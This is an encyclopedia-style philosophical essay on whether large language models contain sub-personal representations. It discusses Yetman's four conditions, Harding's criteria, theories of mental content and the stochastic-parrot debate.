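# Sub-personal representations in large language models as an explanation of their behaviour

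## What is a sub-personal representation, and why do scientists posit one?

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that a system uses as a stand-in for some feature when guiding its behaviour. The feature may be in the world, like the layout of a town, or in the system's own input, like the grammatical number of a noun. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain a great deal of human and animal behaviour by positing such states, including many that the person or animal is unaware of. In recent years some philosophers and computer scientists have offered the same kind of explanation for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often still give sensible answers when a user rewords a question or combines familiar elements in a new way. Other researchers doubt that the explanation applies to language models. On their view, a model combines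 patterns from the text it learned from, and nothing inside it stands in for anything.

### The personal and the sub-personal

Suppose Anna swerves on her bicycle because she sees a car door opening. This explanation applies a psychological word, "sees", to Anna as a whole. A neuroscientist might explain the same swerve by applying psychological-sounding descriptions to parts of Anna, such as one group of cells in her visual system that signals an edge and another that signals the direction in which the edge is moving. The two explanations can both be true. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal level" for the first kind of explanation and "sub-personal level" for the second.

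In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) gives three standard examples of sub-personal representations: the cognitive map, the feature detector and the parse tree. A cognitive map is a set of internal states whose relations to one another mirror the relations between places. A rat with such a map can head for food from a corner of the maze where it has never started before. A feature detector is a cell or group of cells that becomes active when a particular feature is present, such as a vertical edge in one patch of the visual field. A parse tree is the grammatical structure that a language-processing system assigns to a sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the tree attaches "to the cabinet" to "keys". This is why the verb is "are" rather than "is", and speakers get it right even if they have never heard of a parse tree.

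Experiments on reaching show that sub-personal representations can guide action without the person's knowledge. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes studies in which experimenters moved a target during a rapid eye movement, so the subject could not notice the change. The subject's hand still corrected its course and landed on the target. Something in the motor system kept track of the new position, but it would be odd to say that the subject believed the target had moved.

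Philosophers disagree about exactly how to draw the line between personal and subpersonal. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, complained that other philosophers apply the two terms to states, facts, explanations, events and levels alike. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) still found confusion, and proposed applying the terms primarily to descriptive statements and only derivatively to explanations. Shea uses "subpersonal" for representations whose content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying the person's beliefs, on giving reasons to other people, or on having the structure of a sentence. He says he does not mean to contrast a whole organism with its parts.

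On the simplest reading for language models, which stays close to Dennett's, a sub-personal state belongs to a part or process of a system, not to the system as a believer, thinker or speaker. The notion is useful because it lets a researcher ask whether a network contains something like a parse tree without first deciding whether the network is the kind of thing that has beliefs.

### Vehicle and content

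A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. Shea illustrates the difference with the word "barn", which means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. The marks on the page are the same vehicle in both cases, but their content differs because English and Swedish readers process them differently.

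Another of Shea's examples is Moniac, a computer that uses water to calculate how money flows through the British economy. The vehicles are the water levels in its tanks, and their contents are quantities such as national income, imports and tax. The water moves as it does because of its physical properties and the shape of the plumbing, and no part of the machine has to understand economics. The designers arranged the plumbing so that the movements of the water correspond to movements of money. Shea thinks brains work in a comparable way, with evolution and learning in place of the designers. This answers the worry that somebody inside would have to read inner representations. A state gets its content from its connections to the world and to the rest of the system, and the system only has to process it suitably.

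In a brain the vehicle may be a pattern of firing across many cells. Shea holds that the same sort of account applies to deep neural networks, which include language models, and where the obvious candidates are patterns in the numbers that the network computes. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues against looking for a single type of vehicle, or a single format, in a network. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, warn that applying assumptions about maps, diagrams and words to representations inside brains or AI systems leads to difficulties. Unlike a street map, a pattern of numbers in a network has no user who looks at it.

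### Marr's levels

To say that a system contains representations is to make a claim about how it works. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. A computational explanation describes what the system computes and why. An algorithmic explanation describes which internal items stand for the inputs, outputs and intermediate results, and what steps lead from one to the next. An implementational explanation describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

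For the multiplication of 23 by 14, the computational level specifies only the function, which maps two numbers to their product, here 322. A pupil can compute this function with different algorithms, such as long multiplication (23 × 4 = 92, 23 × 10 = 230, 92 + 230 = 322), adding up fourteen 23s, or looking up the answer in a printed table. Each algorithm can be implemented in different ways, such as with pencil and paper, Babbage's cogs or the voltages in a chip.

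A teacher who sees only that a pupil answered 322 to 23 × 14 cannot tell which method the pupil used. The pupil did use a particular method, though, and mistakes can reveal it. A pupil who multiplies in columns and misremembers 3 × 4 as 13 will write 93 for the first partial product and 323 for the total, while her second partial product stays correct. Shea argues more generally that if inner representations are real states of the system, an error in one of them should spread to the steps that depend on it, in ways that fit the mistaken content, and should not affect earlier steps. If the representations were only an observer's convenient summary of the behaviour, there would be no obvious reason to expect errors to follow that pattern.

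Yetman places the question about language models at this algorithmic level. The question is whether a model produces its outputs by processing representations or entirely by memorisation and a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs so that answers are retrieved rather than computed. Two models could in principle give the same answers to a finite set of questions even if one processed representations and the other only retrieved stored answers.

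### What one gains by positing a representation

Shea gives the example of a squirrel raiding a bird feeder on top of a pole. It crawls along a thin branch in the wind, loses its balance and recovers, gets past a collar meant to keep squirrels off, and reaches the nuts. If it falls, it can try again from the ground.

One could explain the squirrel's successful trip along the branch by tracing every nerve impulse and muscle contraction, and that explanation might be complete and correct. But the trip along the fence involves other muscles, in another order, in response to other stimuli, so it needs its own causal explanation, as does the climb from the ground. Yetman borrows the squirrel to make the point that without representations, we get a separate explanation for each route. If we attribute to the squirrel states that stand for its goal and for the spatial layout, one explanation covers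 all the routes. It also predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed. If the squirrel starts from the garden shed, it should make for the feeder from there, and if someone moves the feeder overnight, the squirrel should at first head for where it used to be.

Yetman concedes that a claim can easily unify many events without explaining any of them. "What happens, happens", for example, is true of every event. The representational explanation is worth positing because it is general and still rules out some outcomes.

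Shea introduces the squirrel as an example of an outcome that comes about robustly, but he adds that such outcomes need not depend on represented goals. A rubbery arm that shakes at random may get a peg into a hole from many starting positions. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions will land some of them in a patch of light, wherever the patch is. So the squirrel's success from many directions is a reason to look for a representation, which would explain that success if it were there, but it does not show that the squirrel has one.

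Shea gives a reason to expect representations in systems that learn. Natural selection and learning both favour systems that bring about certain outcomes robustly. One way for a system to do this is to calculate with internal states that correlate with, or share a structure with, the features that matter to the task. This reasoning extends to artificial networks that acquire their abilities through training, but it makes representations in them likely at best, because there are other ways to achieve robust outcomes.

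### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a system that learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives an account of which only a few elements matter here.

The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recalculates the numbers for a token, mixing in information from other tokens in the text, so that the numbers for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to reflect the fact that "it" refers to the class. At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

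$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Given "To be or not to", a good model assigns a high probability to "be". To write a longer text, the system adds a probable token to the input and repeats the calculation.

The *weights*, which are the strengths of the connections in the network, determine how each layer recalculates the numbers. During training, an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. Developers of chatbots then train the model further on examples of good conversation and on human rankings of its answers. The weights stay fixed after training, but the *activations*, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input, change with every input. To find out whether a model represents some feature of its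 input sentence, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers usually look for the vehicle among the activations.

### Robust, systematic, flexible, zero-shot

Yetman (2024), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, picked out the behaviour that most needs this kind of explanation with four terms.

Behaviour is *robust* if it stays the same in kind when surrounding conditions change slightly. If a model robustly prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", it should also do so after "The keys to the old oak cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet in the hall". The definition covers changes that could occur as well as those someone has tried. Robust behaviour can also be incorrect. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would make the same mistake in all three cases, continuing each phrase with "is".

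Behaviour is *systematic* when a system that can handle one combination of elements can also handle related combinations. In a stock example from the philosophy of language, which Millière and Buckner use, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A model that answered questions about who loves whom correctly for the first sentence but at random for the second would not be behaving systematically.

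Behaviour is *flexible* if it uses the same information in new tasks. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Marta left her umbrella on the train." A model might use this information to answer a question about where the umbrella is, to correct a later sentence that puts it in the office, and to suggest that Marta ring the railway's lost-property desk. Flexibility and robustness go together because, as Shea observes, keeping one thing constant often requires other things to vary. For example, a person wearing goggles that shift the visual scene can keep touching a target by learning to reach differently.

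A task is *zero-shot* if the prompt contains no worked examples of it. "Translate 'the cat is asleep' into French" is a zero-shot request, but it would not be if five English sentences with their French translations came before it. The term describes only the prompt, and the training data may have contained any number of translations. Zero-shot success therefore can't come from copying the pattern of examples in the prompt, though the training data may have included something very similar to the task.

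### Yetman's thesis

Yetman presented the thesis at the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society in Rotterdam in July 2024, and it was published as a one-page abstract in the proceedings. The abstract recommends what Yetman calls a conservative methodology, in which the researcher starts from a particular behaviour of a model and asks what would explain it, instead of speculating about the model's internal workings before there is evidence. According to Yetman, when the performance is robust, systematic and flexible, especially in zero-shot settings, attributing sub-personal representations is key to explaining it. Yetman adds that scores on behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model has representations, because neither a system's performance (what it does) nor its competence (the internal capacity behind it) determines the other.

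Yetman's longer 2025 paper goes further than the abstract, which defended a way of explaining behaviour. It argues that representation-based information processing, of the sort implicated in biological cognition, does in fact drive part of what language models do. To support this, the paper adds four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to count as a representation, an argument against the look-up table as a general account, and a defence of techniques for examining and altering a model's internal states. It relies mainly on robustness, where the abstract used several terms, and counts flexible, generalisable behaviour as robust. As of October 2026, the paper still appears to circulate only as a manuscript marked "forthcoming in Ergo", an open-access philosophy journal.

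Yetman's thesis is that representations explain only part of language models' behaviour. Yetman accepts that the models sometimes simply retrieve what they have memorised, so an example of a model reciting its training text is no objection. But because the thesis is limited in this way, it can't be used to predict which behaviour involves representations, and Yetman acknowledges that the paper has no systematic account of that.

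Yetman also takes no position on the personal level, including whether a model's representations amount to thoughts, beliefs, concepts or knowledge, or give it any understanding. Those questions are separate from whether the model has sub-personal representations, as the human case shows. A speaker who produces "the keys to the cabinet are" may well have a parse tree somewhere in her language system without having any beliefs about it. Even if researchers found something similar in a model, they would need much more argument to credit the model with a belief.

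Yetman is also neutral about whether the representations are of features of text only or of features of the world that the text describes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) addresses this question for models whose inputs, outputs and training data are only text. Such a model might have one pattern of activations for sentences about Paris and another for sentences about Rome. These patterns could represent the two cities, or only the differences in which words tend to appear near "Paris" and "Rome" in text.

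## When does an internal state count as a representation?

Yetman's thesis would be trivially true if "representation" meant what it usually means in machine learning. Engineers tend to use the word for any set of numbers that a network computes between input and output. In that sense, even a network that only retrieved memorised answers would have representations, because it also computes such numbers.

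Other fields use the word loosely too. Poldrack (2021) notes that neuroscientists apply it widely to systematic relationships between neural activity and features of the external world. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, counts at least four notions in use: a person's own thoughts and experiences; patterns of activation that vary with something of interest; anything that does the job of standing for something; and schemes for mapping a class of contents onto a class of physical configurations. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) uses subscripts to distinguish things that stand in a representational relation from "representations" in the functional sense common in discussions of networks and brains.

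The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2015) that defining cognition in terms of representation encourages notions of representation that explain nothing. If all cognition must involve representations, then whatever a scientist finds inside a thinking system has to count as one. He complained that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". To say anything interesting about language models, Yetman needs a notion of representation that a network could fail to satisfy.

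### Yetman's four conditions

According to Yetman, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** S can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** S's exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to z.
- **Role:** R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning that it is one of the causes at work in the mechanism behind it.

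The system can be a person, a fish or a computer. The conditions cover only states that register how things are. A state that stood for a goal, like the squirrel's goal of reaching the bird feeder, would need a separate account.

Yetman explains the conditions with a paper map of Toronto. The map is only an analogy for an internal state, because it is outside its user's head, but it makes clear what each condition rules out.

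**Information.** A map can carry information about Toronto's streets without being complete or fully accurate. A sheet of lines drawn at random carries none. Yetman measures information as *mutual information*. Informally, two variables share mutual information if learning the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other, as seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire. "Learning" and "uncertainty" are psychological words, though, and Yetman wants an account that applies below the level of minds, so the official definition is mathematical:

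$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the *entropy* of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Entropy is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose X is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, in a collection where exactly half the subjects are. Then $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Let Y be an internal state of a language model that is either high or low, and suppose it is high for 90% of the plural subjects and low for 90% of the singular ones. The uncertainty that remains once we know Y is

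$$H(X|Y) = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

so the state carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about whether the subject is plural. A state that matched the subject every time would carry the full bit, and a state that matched it half the time would carry nothing.

Yetman's condition requires only that a state carry more than zero bits of information. A state that matched 51% of the time would carry about 0.0003 bits, which is enough to meet the condition. Yetman expects the amount to be much higher in real cases, because a system with limited resources is unlikely to use many of them to exploit such a poor proxy. The measure is also symmetrical. Toronto's streets carry exactly as much information about the map as the map carries about the streets, but nobody thinks the streets represent the map, so the other conditions have to account for the difference.

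Conditions beyond carrying information matter a great deal in a language model, because its internal states carry so much information. If the numbers in the first layer still determine which words the sentence contains, they carry all the information that can be worked out from those words, including whether the number of letters is prime. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises a similar worry about a model that plays a board game. Its activations might preserve only the list of moves, and an outsider who knew the rules could still work out the position from them.

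**Exploitability.** Information has no causal powers of its own, so Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit it. The system's behaviour towards the feature that a state carries information about must be able to depend on that state in a way that fits the state's content. Someone who can navigate by the Toronto map meets this condition, but someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk does not, even though the map carries just as much information about the streets. Similarly, a model can't exploit the information about primes in its first layer if its later layers have no means of working out whether a number is prime.

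**Behaviour.** The information must enable robust behaviour, not just a single success. A tourist who glances at the map once and happens to set off in the right direction, but would have got lost at the next corner, does not meet this condition. Yetman deliberately chooses the word "enables", which is weak enough that a pair of glasses also enables its owner to navigate. A stronger word such as "guarantees" would be too strict, because what a representation does for a system always depends on the algorithm that processes it.

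An internal state counts as a representation only if the information it carries plays a role in the system's behaviour. Yetman relies on this condition to avoid finding representations everywhere. A driver who knows the way by heart may have a map in the glove compartment. The map carries information about the streets that the driver could use, but it plays no part in the journey. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it and about the conventions of modern map-making, because it would have looked different if those had been different. But the driver's behaviour has nothing to do with ink, so the map does not represent the ink for the driver, though it could for a detective tracing a forgery.

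The behaviour condition makes the exploitability condition redundant, since the system must be able to exploit the information if doing so enables the behaviour. This redundancy does no harm in a list of sufficient conditions, and it is convenient for experiments because researchers can look for exploitable information with probes, and for behaviour and role by intervening on the model's activations.

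### Are the conditions strict enough?

The four conditions do not clearly exclude reflexes, in which a stimulus triggers a response directly, although Yetman contrasts reflexes with behaviour that relies on representations. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, a nerve signal runs to the spinal cord, another runs back, and the leg kicks. The incoming signal carries information about the tap and is part of the mechanism that produces the kick. The kick depends on this signal and occurs under a wide range of conditions. Taken literally, the four conditions make the signal a representation of the tap, which is close to the usage Ramsey objected to.

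One solution is to read "robust behaviour" more strictly, so that the same state must serve several different activities. A map would meet this requirement because it can guide many journeys, but the signal in the reflex would not, because it only produces a kick. This reading fits Yetman's statement elsewhere that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks, but the wording of the condition does not require it.

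Another option is to accept the signal as a very thin representation and treat representation as a matter of degree. Goldstein and Levinstein do this with a similar set of conditions. They allow that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may satisfy some of them to some degree, and argue that language models satisfy them to a higher degree. If they are right, we learn rather little from knowing only that a model represents number. We also need to know how much of the model's behaviour depends on the state, and over how wide a range of inputs.

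### Harding's three criteria

Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that researchers often explain a language model's mistakes by saying what the model took a word to be. In one of her invented examples, researchers have trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Someone suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we first need to know what it means for a model to represent a word as a verb.

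Harding divides the model in two at some layer. The part before that layer produces a set of activations for each input, and the part after it turns those activations into an output. She then takes a particular task, such as sorting sentences, and considers the pattern of activations over all the inputs in that task. The pattern represents a property, such as part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

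- **Information:** the pattern of activations bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

Harding's information criterion is nearly identical to Yetman's condition. It uses the same formula but requires a "sufficiently high" value, not just one above zero. Harding also points out that mutual information is a property of the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. The activations for one sentence are a single fixed value, so on their own they carry no mutual information. They are informative only relative to a way of decoding them that works across the pattern.

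Harding's criterion of use covers roughly what Yetman splits into behaviour and role. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition, and takes them from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. She thinks engineers could treat them as crudely necessary and sufficient for practical purposes.

### One task or many?

Harding's claims about representation are relative to a task. She stipulates the task to avoid the dispute about whether a model's internal states can refer to the world independently of human interpretation. Stipulating a task also suits experiments, which always examine a model performing a particular task.

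Yetman objects that such claims explain too little. If Maria has a map of Toronto, this helps explain how she gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and it would equally help explain how she gets between any two other places in the city. If we could say only that she has a map for that one trip, we would have explained only that trip. A state in a language model that represented the subject as plural should likewise help explain why the model writes "are", why it goes on to write "they", and how it answers when asked whether there was more than one key.

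Yetman is right that the general claim explains more, but it also takes more evidence to establish. An experiment on verbs doesn't show whether the model relies on the same state when it chooses a pronoun. Yetman's account is also partly relative, since Yetman grants that how robust a behaviour is depends on the task and the environment, and that a state can play the role of a representation in one context and not in another, like a sculpture used as a paperweight. So the two accounts can work together. A researcher could establish Harding's kind of claim for verbs, then for pronouns, then for questions, and make Yetman's general claim if the model relied on the same state each time.

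### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

The deeper disagreement is about error. Harding includes misrepresentation in her account because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, and she distinguishes it from not representing a property at all. If BERT's activations carry no information about parts of speech, the model does not represent parts of speech, and its mistake about the waltzes has some other cause. If the activations generally carry this information, but the later layers process "waltzes" as a verb in this sentence, the model misrepresents the word. In that case, changing only the activations that mark the word's part of speech, so that they mark it as a noun, should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

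Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list, as part of a broader argument against tying representation to success. Some philosophers, including Shea, hold that correct representation explains successful behaviour and misrepresentation explains unsuccessful behaviour. Yetman describes a driver who holds the Toronto map so that its compass rose points the opposite way to a real compass. This driver will reliably go the wrong way, and the map is part of the reason. If we tied representation to success, we would have to say that this driver has no map while a driver who holds it the right way round does, which is obviously false.

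The connection can also fail with an inaccurate map. If a map is wrong about everything except Toronto's highways, a driver who stays on them will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves; we always have to add how the system uses the state.

Together, the examples show that someone can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. But neither counts against Harding's criterion, which only requires that a representation *could* be wrong. The map that the driver reads backwards is accurate but might not have been, and the highways map is wrong about most of the city. Harding has also weakened the link she draws between accuracy and success. In the first version of her paper, in 2023, she wrote that misrepresentation is precisely what explains a model's failure on a particular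 input. In the later version, she treats it as only one source of failure and says that it usually, but not always, makes performance worse.

Yetman has another argument that does bear on the criterion. Knowledge cannot misrepresent, because nobody can know something false, yet we would not want to deny that knowledge is a representation. One can reply that a person who knows that Ottawa is in Ontario also believes it, and that the belief could have been false. We would not then have called it knowledge, but the person would still have been in a state that represented Ottawa as being in Ontario.

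The argument for the criterion is that a state which cannot be wrong has no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sums up this common view as "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing". In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two senses of "mean" that help to show why people hold it. In one sense, spots on the face mean measles. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles, so they cannot be mistaken. In the other sense, a doctor's note that reads "measles" still means measles when the patient has something else, and the note is then wrong. A representation seems more like the note than the spots.

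Suppose the state that carries 0.531 bits about plural subjects is high for "The bunch of keys", where the subject is singular. The model may have misrepresented the subject as plural, or the state may have correctly represented something else, such as whether the nearest noun is plural. We cannot tell which from the figure of 0.531 bits, because it measures a correlation over many sentences. A state that matched the subject only 10% of the time would carry exactly the same amount. If we are free to redescribe every mismatch as a correct representation of some other feature, the state can never be wrong, and it becomes hard to say why it was ever about the subject.

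Yetman's four conditions do not solve this problem, and Yetman says that the paper has no account of what determines the content of a model's representations. A state that correlates with both the grammatical number of the subject and that of the nearest noun might well meet all four conditions for both.

Even so, the two accounts will usually agree about which states are representations. If a state meets Yetman's conditions, the later layers respond to its high value in a way that suits a plural subject. An experimenter could force the state to be high for a sentence with a singular subject, and the model would treat the subject as plural. It is natural to call this misrepresentation, and Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. The disagreement matters more when a researcher wants to say exactly what a state represents, or to attribute a particular mistake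 to it.

### What other theories would change

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from a survey of the main philosophical theories of mental representation. Internal states should carry information, cause behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They want to know whether models have beliefs, so they look for states that are true or false of the world. Several of the theories would also call for a different list if it were meant only for sub-personal states.

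*Informational* theories could make the information condition much stricter. For Fred Dretske, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. The state that matches the subject 90% of the time would not carry the information that the subject is plural. Other theorists only require that the state raise the probability, which it does here, from 50% to 90%. Dretske's definition also makes error impossible, since no state can carry the information that a singular subject is plural. His solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period, so it can later occur in error, when that thing is absent.

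*Structural* theories require every representation to mirror the structure of what it represents, as a cognitive map does. Yetman treats mirroring as one way for a state to carry information but does not require it. A state that is just high or low for plural or singular has almost no structure that could mirror anything. Structure also cannot settle what a state represents because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, many things can share the same structure. A grid of lines would fit parts of downtown Toronto and of many other cities. Some defenders of structural theories add that a system must be able to use its representation when the thing represented is absent, as a driver can plan a route at the kitchen table. Shea disagrees, and counts simpler states as representations even if they are never decoupled from the immediate environment.

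*Function-based* theories, also known as teleosemantic theories, hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on why evolution or learning kept it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with such states were better at hunting flies, so natural selection favoured them. If the state occurs when no such object is present, it is in error, because it is failing to perform the function for which evolution selected it. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this ability to explain error as an advantage. He adds that the theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on the organism's past.

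Goldstein and Levinstein think training a neural network is similar enough to natural selection for a historical theory of representation to apply, because training keeps weights that reduce the model's prediction error. But on a strictly historical theory, a network that got the same weights as a trained one by chance would represent nothing, even though it behaved identically. Yetman's conditions don't mention history, so either both networks meet them or neither does.

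Shea's own theory combines several of these ideas. As Harding summarises it, a component represents something if it carries information that helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must also hold for a single reason, not by coincidence. Shea would therefore add a history of selection or learning, and a reason for the correlation, to Yetman's list. Both help with the problem of error. If training shaped the model's state because it helped the model to match verbs to their subjects, we have a reason to say that the state misrepresents "The bunch of keys", and not that it correctly represents some other feature.

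Cao's approach is more pragmatic and has weaker requirements. For Cao, a state is a representation if researchers can identify it as one, recognise it again, and manipulate it to get the effects they would expect of a representation. Yetman agrees with Cao on one requirement, that changing a representation should change the behaviour that depends on it in ways that make sense given its content. A pragmatist has little need for facts about the network's history. The drawback is that research groups with different purposes might disagree about what a state represents, and there might be no further fact to settle which is right.

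### Can the conditions show that a representation is absent?

Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient, stays neutral about whether any of them is necessary, and doubts that anyone can give a full definition of representation. On this view, a state that meets all four conditions is a representation, but a state that fails one might still represent something in a way the conditions don't cover.

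Yetman still draws negative conclusions from the conditions, and each of these inferences treats a condition as necessary. Yetman concludes that the Toronto map does not represent ink, because it fails the role condition for ink. If removing a state does not affect the relevant behaviour as its supposed content would predict, Yetman holds that the state is not playing the role of a representation there. If every probe fails to find information about a feature, Yetman takes this as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing, and says that the model is probably relying on something else, such as a look-up table.

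This is easy to defend for the role condition. If a representation is a state that a system *uses* as a stand-in, a state that plays no part in some behaviour does not serve as a representation for that behaviour. This rules out the ink and the map in the glove compartment.

The information condition may also rule out some states that misrepresent. Harding says that a pattern of activations does not represent a property if it carries no correlational information about that property. Suppose a fuel gauge is stuck at "full". Its reading never changes, so it carries no information about how much fuel is in the tank. A driver who trusts it will run out of petrol, and most of us would say that the gauge was wrong about the fuel. A function-based theorist can agree, because the gauge's function is to show the fuel level. But the gauge fails the information condition, so by Yetman's and Harding's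 standards it does not represent the fuel level at all. If a network contained a state like this, a search for information would miss it.

Showing that a whole model lacks a representation is also much harder than showing that a particular state is not a representation. To establish that a model has no representation of the subject's number, researchers would have to rule out every layer and every combination of activations, including combinations they had not thought to examine, which no finite series of failed searches can do.

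Researchers can still reasonably conclude that a model lacks a particular representation if another explanation accounts for its behaviour well enough. The earlier model that always matches its verbs to the nearest noun is an example. That rule predicts both its correct answers and mistakes such as "The bunch of keys are". If the rule accounts for all the model's successes and mistakes with verbs, and researchers find no state that tracks the subject's number and affects the model's behaviour when altered, they have no reason to posit one. The model may still represent the number of the nearest noun. And if someone later found that it used "it" for the bunch and "they" for the keys, the researchers would have to look again for a state that tracks the subject's number.

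## Can a model's design and training settle the question?

Searching a trained network for a representation takes a lot of work, and a failed search proves little. It would be much easier to settle the question from the model's design, training text and training task, without looking inside it. Several researchers have tried this and reached opposite conclusions. Some infer that a system trained only to predict text can only recombine text, while others infer that a system that predicts text so well must contain a model of whatever produced it.

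### Learning from text alone

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. In the retelling in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026), the octopus observes the messages that two people send each other but never the world they share. In the original version, it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can make small talk, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't suggest anything useful. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning depends on speakers' intentions and on the world outside the text.

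The argument does not depend on how clever the octopus is. Whatever it computes, it computes from the messages, and if two situations produce the same message, no amount of processing will reveal which one the speaker is in. Cheng and Cotterell turned this thought into a theorem. It limits how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning M from any representation of the utterance U. The limit depends on how much uncertainty about the meaning remains once we know the words, and this uncertainty has two parts:

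$$H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)$$

Here C is the context. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who knew the context. The second is the information that the context would add to the words, and a listener who has only the words is more uncertain by that amount.

Mandarin speakers, for example, often drop a pronoun when context makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which drop the pronoun. They trained decoders to identify the intended pronoun from the activations each line produced in six models. The theorem capped accuracy at about 93%. None of the decoders did much better than 85%, which is the accuracy of reading off the pronoun where there is one and guessing "I" everywhere else.

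The theorem limits how accurately a model's states can reflect what a speaker means, but it gives no reason to think the model has no representations. A state that matched its feature 93% of the time would easily meet Yetman's information condition. The same limit applies to a person who reads the subtitles one line at a time with the picture switched off. The limit also does not apply to features of the text itself. For example, the words "The keys to the cabinet" show that the subject is plural, so a model that has only the words could track the subject's number perfectly. Since Yetman takes no position on whether models represent text or the world, one could accept everything Bender and Koller say about meaning and still accept Yetman's thesis.

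### From predicting text to stitching it together

In the 2021 paper that made the phrase "stochastic parrot" famous, Bender and three co-authors described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", which it has observed in its training data and combines according to their probabilities. Yetman points out that this description has two readings. It might mean only that a model produces text that follows the distribution of words in a large body of text. That is true, but it describes only the task, so any successful method of predicting text would fit it. Or it might mean that the model draws at random from a look-up table of word combinations stored during training. This second reading is a claim about the algorithm, and it conflicts with Yetman's thesis.

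An older kind of language model did work by counting, which makes it easy to assume that a model's task determines its algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe these *n-gram* models, which tally how often each short sequence of words occurs. To continue "The best pet is a", the model compares how often "dog" and "cat" followed those words in its training text. On what Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view, today's models do the same at an unprecedented scale.

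But two systems trained on the same task can perform it by different methods, as two pupils can when they multiply 23 by 14. If we conclude from a model's training in token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does, we commit what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". We mistake what shaped the model for a full description of what it does, and we overlook the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares this inference to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river has its particular tributaries.

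The sceptic can reply that the training task visibly affects behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, accuracy still depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. Someone who considered only the training task could have predicted this, so it is a success for the sceptic's approach. But the result does not show what is inside the model, because a model with a parse tree would also have learned to favour probable words from the same training task.

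Facts about a model's design settle some questions. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory sets provable limits on what the usual language model architecture can compute under various constraints. But a proof that this architecture can't solve a problem rules out every method, representational or not, and doesn't show which method a model uses for the problems it does solve.

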